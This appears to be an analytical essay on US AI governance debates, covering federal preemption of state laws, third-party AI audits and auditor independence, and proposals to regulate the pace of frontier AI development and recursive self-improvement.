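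Zweifel-Keegan has not publicly taken a side on preemption in this writing, though his wording sometimes leans towards the states. In *The plan to trade kids' safety rules for AI preemption* (June 2026), he described the White House's aim as blocking state action that would turn "best practices into mandates". The administration would say that it wants to spare companies a patchwork of conflicting rules. His wording suggests that the states were only requiring what responsible companies do anyway, which is true of some state laws but not of a ban on certain kinds of pricing. The IAPP has no clear reason to favor either side, because conflicting state laws create work for its members and a national law would too.

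States still had their AI laws at the start of December 2026, a year after President Trump signed an executive order against them. Gibson Dunn's *President Trump’s Latest Executive Order on AI Seeks to Preempt State Laws* (2025) had advised companies to expect states to keep passing and enforcing such laws. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a national framework, but Morgan Lewis' *White House AI Framework Puts Federal Preemption at the Center* (2026) explained that the request did not itself change the law. In June, Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, offered a narrower version. Zweifel-Keegan noted in *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI* that their draft would displace only state laws on developing AI models, apparently leaving states free to regulate how people use them, and that the preemption would end after three years.

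At a Washington event on 1 December, the Utah legislator Doug Fiefia said of a similar provision that even three years is "a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, wanted one standard across all 50 states. As an example of the difficulties companies face, he said some laws make them verify users' ages while restricting the personal data they can use to do it. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, was also willing to accept a national standard if Congress matched the strongest state protections and overrode state law only where it directly conflicted with federal law.

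## His arguments on AI audits and frontier AI rules

Whether AI standards are set nationally or state by state, people outside a company need a way to tell whether it has complied. Lawmakers increasingly want third-party audits, in which someone who belongs to neither the developer nor the user of an AI system examines the system or the company that built it. Zweifel-Keegan's earlier defence of self-regulation depended on such outside checks, and his columns remain sympathetic to them, but he has also asked who would oversee the auditors.

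### A hiring tool under the AI Civil Rights Act

In late September 2024, Zweifel-Keegan's column *The proposed AI Civil Rights Act would require audits* explained a bill that Senators Ed Markey and Mazie Hirono had introduced that week. The column is mostly reporting. The bill covers algorithms that materially affect people's jobs, housing, health care, treatment by the police and courts, and much else. *AI Civil Rights Act Section by Section*, from Markey's office, explains that the bill would also ban discriminatory uses. The ban extends to "disparate impact", where a system that looks neutral disadvantages people of, for example, a particular race or sex.

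Suppose a software company (the developer) sells a tool that ranks job applicants, and a hospital chain (the deployer) wants to use it. Before the tool goes into use, each must do a preliminary evaluation of whether it could plausibly cause harm, such as ranking women below equally qualified men. If it could, they must hire an independent auditor with no conflict of interest to examine the tool's design, training and safeguards.

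Once the hospital chain is using the tool, it must check every year whether harm has occurred. If it finds none, it records this and reports it to the FTC. If it finds harm, an independent auditor must do a full assessment, which covers disparate impact, the validity of the model and the steps taken to reduce harm. The chain then has 30 days to send the developer a summary. Every year the developer collects the assessments from all its customers, reviews whether they are following their contracts and considers changing the tool. The combined assessments could reveal problems that no single customer would notice, since one hospital chain may hire too few people for a pattern to show.

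Zweifel-Keegan's headline describes the bill as requiring "audits all the way down", which is a little misleading because the bill brings in an outside auditor only after one of the companies has decided that harm is plausible or real. A hospital chain that looks carelessly, or doesn't want to pay for an audit, can find no harm and carry on. The FTC would receive the chain's report but would need enough staff to tell whether the finding was careful.

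New York City's law on hiring software shows how an audit requirement can fail. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, interviewed 17 practitioners and experts for a study of the law. Its researchers could identify only around 20 employers in the city that had completed and published an audit, and they concluded that the law had "resoundingly failed" to create an auditing system that made hiring fairer. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the state comptroller later found that the city did little proactive enforcement and reviewed the audits inadequately. Markey's bill is much broader than the city's law, but it too would rely on companies to recognise when they need an auditor.

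### Who audits the auditors

In the column, Zweifel-Keegan argues that audits face a version of infinite regress, the philosophical problem that every belief needs a justification, which needs another, without end. If an auditor vouches for the hiring tool, somebody may have to vouch for the auditor, and then for whoever did that. He observes that the bill "does not directly grapple" with this problem, although it does require auditors to be free of conflicts of interest.

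His answer draws on two theories of knowledge. Coherentism holds that a belief is justified if it fits into a coherent system of beliefs. Infinitism accepts the endless chain, provided that each link adds some justification. For AI, he hoped for "structures with internal coherence" that build on the best practices already emerging, with each step towards accountability adding some trust.

This is an attractive way to think about oversight, but coherentism is the weaker half of it. The standard objection to coherentism is that beliefs can fit together and still be false. Likewise, the developer, the hospital chain and the auditor could all use the same flawed test for bias, and their reports would agree. Infinitism is more useful because it requires each further check to add support. A second auditor who reruns the test on new applicants adds something, while one who confirms that the first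 report was filed on time adds almost nothing. A legislator could use that difference to decide which layers of checking to keep, though Zweifel-Keegan doesn't take the idea that far.

He also leaves out foundationalism, the best-known alternative, which holds that the chain ends in something that needs no further support. In practice, oversight usually ends this way, with a regulator or court that can demand evidence and impose penalties. The FTC backed Privacy Shield's complaint bodies, and Markey's bill would give the agency a similar role.

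He suggested setting standards for assessors and gave the VET AI Act as an example. The bill would require the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to write guidelines for evaluating AI systems, but companies would not have to follow them. Under the current text, *S. 2615* (2025), an outside assessor must have relevant expertise, share no owners or employees with the company under assessment, and be able to "demonstrate financial independence" from it. The bill doesn't define financial independence, which is a serious gap if the company is paying the assessor's fee. A committee of up to 20 people would later recommend what qualifications and licences assessors should have.

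The IAPP has an interest in such standards. In response to a federal request for comment, the IAPP (2023) called professional credentials and other independent signs of quality "an essential foundation" for a trustworthy AI governance market, and it issues some of those credentials itself. The committee would also include professional accreditation bodies and non-profit associations of assurance professionals, and the IAPP might well fit both descriptions. The idea is still good, because standards for auditors are of little use if nobody can tell who meets them.

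Neither bill has got far. Zweifel-Keegan predicted "a long path to consideration" for the AI Civil Rights Act, and the 2024 version lapsed when that Congress ended. Government Executive's *Democrats bring back AI civil rights bill* (2025) reported that Markey reintroduced it in December 2025 with Cory Booker, Elizabeth Warren and others. The Senate sent the *Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025* to its commerce committee. John Hickenlooper's VET AI Act went to the same committee in July 2025, and LegiScan's *VET Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) lists no action since. Both bills will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes them first.

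### From finished models to the pace of development

Yearly checks may be enough for a hiring tool but far too infrequent for frontier models. On 4 December 2026, Zweifel-Keegan described two waves of proposals for regulating these models.

The first wave treats a model as an artifact, a finished thing to review at set points in its development. His examples are California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, a similar law in Illinois and the strictest EU rules for general-purpose models. These laws use compute thresholds, so they apply to models trained with more than a certain amount of computation. SB 53, as signed in 2025, set the threshold at 10^26 operations. Duties under these laws include evaluating models before deployment, having a safety framework and reporting incidents.

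The second wave would regulate the pace of AI development. It would mainly address recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable successors, which then do the same. The idea goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a machine better than people at all intellectual work would also be better at designing machines.

Zweifel-Keegan gives two main reasons why he thinks the first wave is under strain. One is that the amount of computation used in training is "not neatly correlated" with what a model can do. He is right, because better training methods can produce the same ability with less computation, so a fixed threshold may miss a dangerous model and catch a harmless one. But a threshold lets a developer work out before training whether the law will apply, while a law based on capabilities would need reliable tests of what models can do.

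The other reason is the speed of research. He cites a November report in which METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, warned that public evidence could not rule out a drastic acceleration of AI research in the next couple of years. By "drastic" METR meant too fast for people to understand the risks and react in time. This is a strong argument against relying on a single test before release. A developer can use a new model in its own research before selling it, and a test just before release comes too late to catch what happens in that period.

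His other evidence is less convincing. The Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, secretly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok in spring 2026 and obtained attack plans that it verified as feasible. This shows that the safeguards on released models failed, but a tougher test before release might have caught the failure. Sexton (2026), in *Check Before Launch*, argues that such tests should be mandatory, as they are for cars and medicines. Testing is now voluntary, and Sexton considers the $15 million budget of the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation too small for systematic work. If so, the United States has barely tried systematic testing before release.

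The second wave can add to the first instead of replacing it. Zweifel-Keegan reports that an expert group convened by California Governor Gavin Newsom recommended adding controls on self-improvement to the state's existing law. He calls the group's report the first government report to show how the two waves could fit together.

He gives much of the credit for the shift to Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, who wrote two essays titled "We Must Pace the Frontier". In the first, Amodei called for independent evaluators to work inside AI companies. In the second, he proposed risk assessments during training and internal use, and mandatory testing by the government or licensed testers, who could block a model. He also proposed restricting developers for 60 to 90 days from using a new frontier model to improve its successors. Zweifel-Keegan compares such measures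 to "odometers and speed limits", and adds that recursive self-improvement "remains a loosely defined concept". The lack of a precise definition is a problem for anyone drafting a law.

He arranges the new safeguards as a ladder, with different overseers at each rung, starting with disclosure of automated research. A House bill from Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, would make developers report every quarter to a new office in the Commerce Department on how much of their research AI was doing and how much people were overseeing it. Developers would have to report again if this changed materially, because a lot could happen in three months if research accelerated. The California experts would also require developers to report the share of their computing power used for automated research, and would give the state's newly regulated AI auditors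 a role in the process.

### Independence and standards

Those auditors come under two laws that Newsom signed on 9 September 2026. SB 813 sets criteria for designating independent verification organisations. AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors by January 2029 and bars unregistered auditors from carrying out the audits the law covers, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). The register partly answers Zweifel-Keegan's 2024 question, since the state will at least know who the auditors are.

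A register does not by itself stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor. Tech Policy Press' *AI Audit Objects, Credentialing, and the Race-to-the-Bottom* warns that without clear regulation, audit quality could keep falling. In Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), Patrick Sullivan of the audit firm A-LIGN asks for rules to keep careless auditors from undercutting careful ones. His firm would benefit from such rules, but TRUSTe's missed checks suggest that the worry is reasonable.

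Auditors of frontier models can depend on developers even when they charge them nothing. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* notes that METR and a few other small groups do the strongest independent work but "survive on whatever access they can negotiate". A developer may refuse further access to an evaluator that embarrasses it. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, would give the work to institutions with a record of serving the public. It suggests pairing the research organisation RAND, for its national security expertise, with a civil liberties group such as the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT).

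The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT) is cautious about outside assessment. Its *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) says that outsiders could reduce conflicts of interest and bring in a wider range of expertise. But its *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system could "do more to protect AI companies than people". CDT thinks New York's hiring law was probably too narrow to change what employers did.

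Miranda Bogen, who directs CDT's AI Governance Lab and formerly led responsible AI strategy at Meta, is more concerned with what happens after an auditor finds a problem. In Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026), she says outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools". Markey's bill would provide one such tool by making discrimination illegal whatever the auditor concluded. Amodei's proposal would provide another, the power to block a model. CDT also warns of "regulatory moats", rules that protect established companies from new competitors, and notes that industry proposals mostly concern catastrophes and may neglect civil rights. A scheme designed around frontier models might not help someone wrongly rejected by a hiring tool.

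Even an independent auditor needs a standard to audit against. Zweifel-Keegan titled another column "What will all these AI auditors be auditing?", a question researchers have also struggled with. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2023) catalogued 438 people and 189 organisations involved in algorithmic auditing or related work, and found audits so poorly defined that claims to have passed one were hard to verify.

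Frontier models make this harder. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) objected that a blueprint for federal rules called for third-party audits and severe-risk tests using methods that "do not yet exist". CDT likewise says it is very difficult to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to know, and sees little agreement about which risks matter most. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, opposed California's laws partly because national and international standards were still developing. The *Washington Examiner* piece instead treats the lack of tests as a reason to license private verifiers, arguing that licensing would attract the money and talent needed to invent them.

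California's laws partly avoid the problem by defining an audit as an assessment of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. An auditor can do much of that now, for example by checking whether a developer ran the tests it promised to run. This is close to the work privacy professionals already do. But such a check won't show whether the tests were any good, and the public may hear only that the company passed an audit. In *Making Sense of the AI Auditing Ecosystem*, Bogen worries about laws that aren't achieving their goals "but make it look like we are".

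### Measuring the pace

A speed limit requires a way to measure speed, and METR has tried to provide one. In another November report, commissioned by Anthropic, it estimated that the company's models had improved as much on benchmarks in one year as they previously would have in two. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance, with "substantial uncertainty". Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, points out that Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public and that the company redacted the evidence METR had found most useful, on the grounds that it might help other companies. The estimate is worth taking seriously, but outsiders cannot check the most useful evidence behind it.

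Other figures are easier to collect but less informative. Anthropic said in May that its model Claude had written 80% of the code the company merged into its software. That number would be easy to include in a quarterly report, but it is a poor measure of pace, because a company whose models write nearly all its code may still spend weeks waiting for experiments to finish.

Amodei's 60-to-90-day restriction avoids part of the difficulty, because a regulator could enforce it by checking dates and records of how the developer used each model. The regulator would still have to decide what counts as a new frontier model and what counts as using one to improve another. For example, it is not obvious whether an engineer would break the rule by asking the new model to fix a bug in the training software.

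For now, developers largely choose how much of this evidence to share. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes the frontier safety accord that AI executives signed with President Trump on 29 September as one of several voluntary measures. It also reports that Republican senators blocked attempts that month to fast-track two AI safety bills. Mandatory disclosure would give regulators information that METR can now see only with a developer's permission, though it would not settle how to measure pace.
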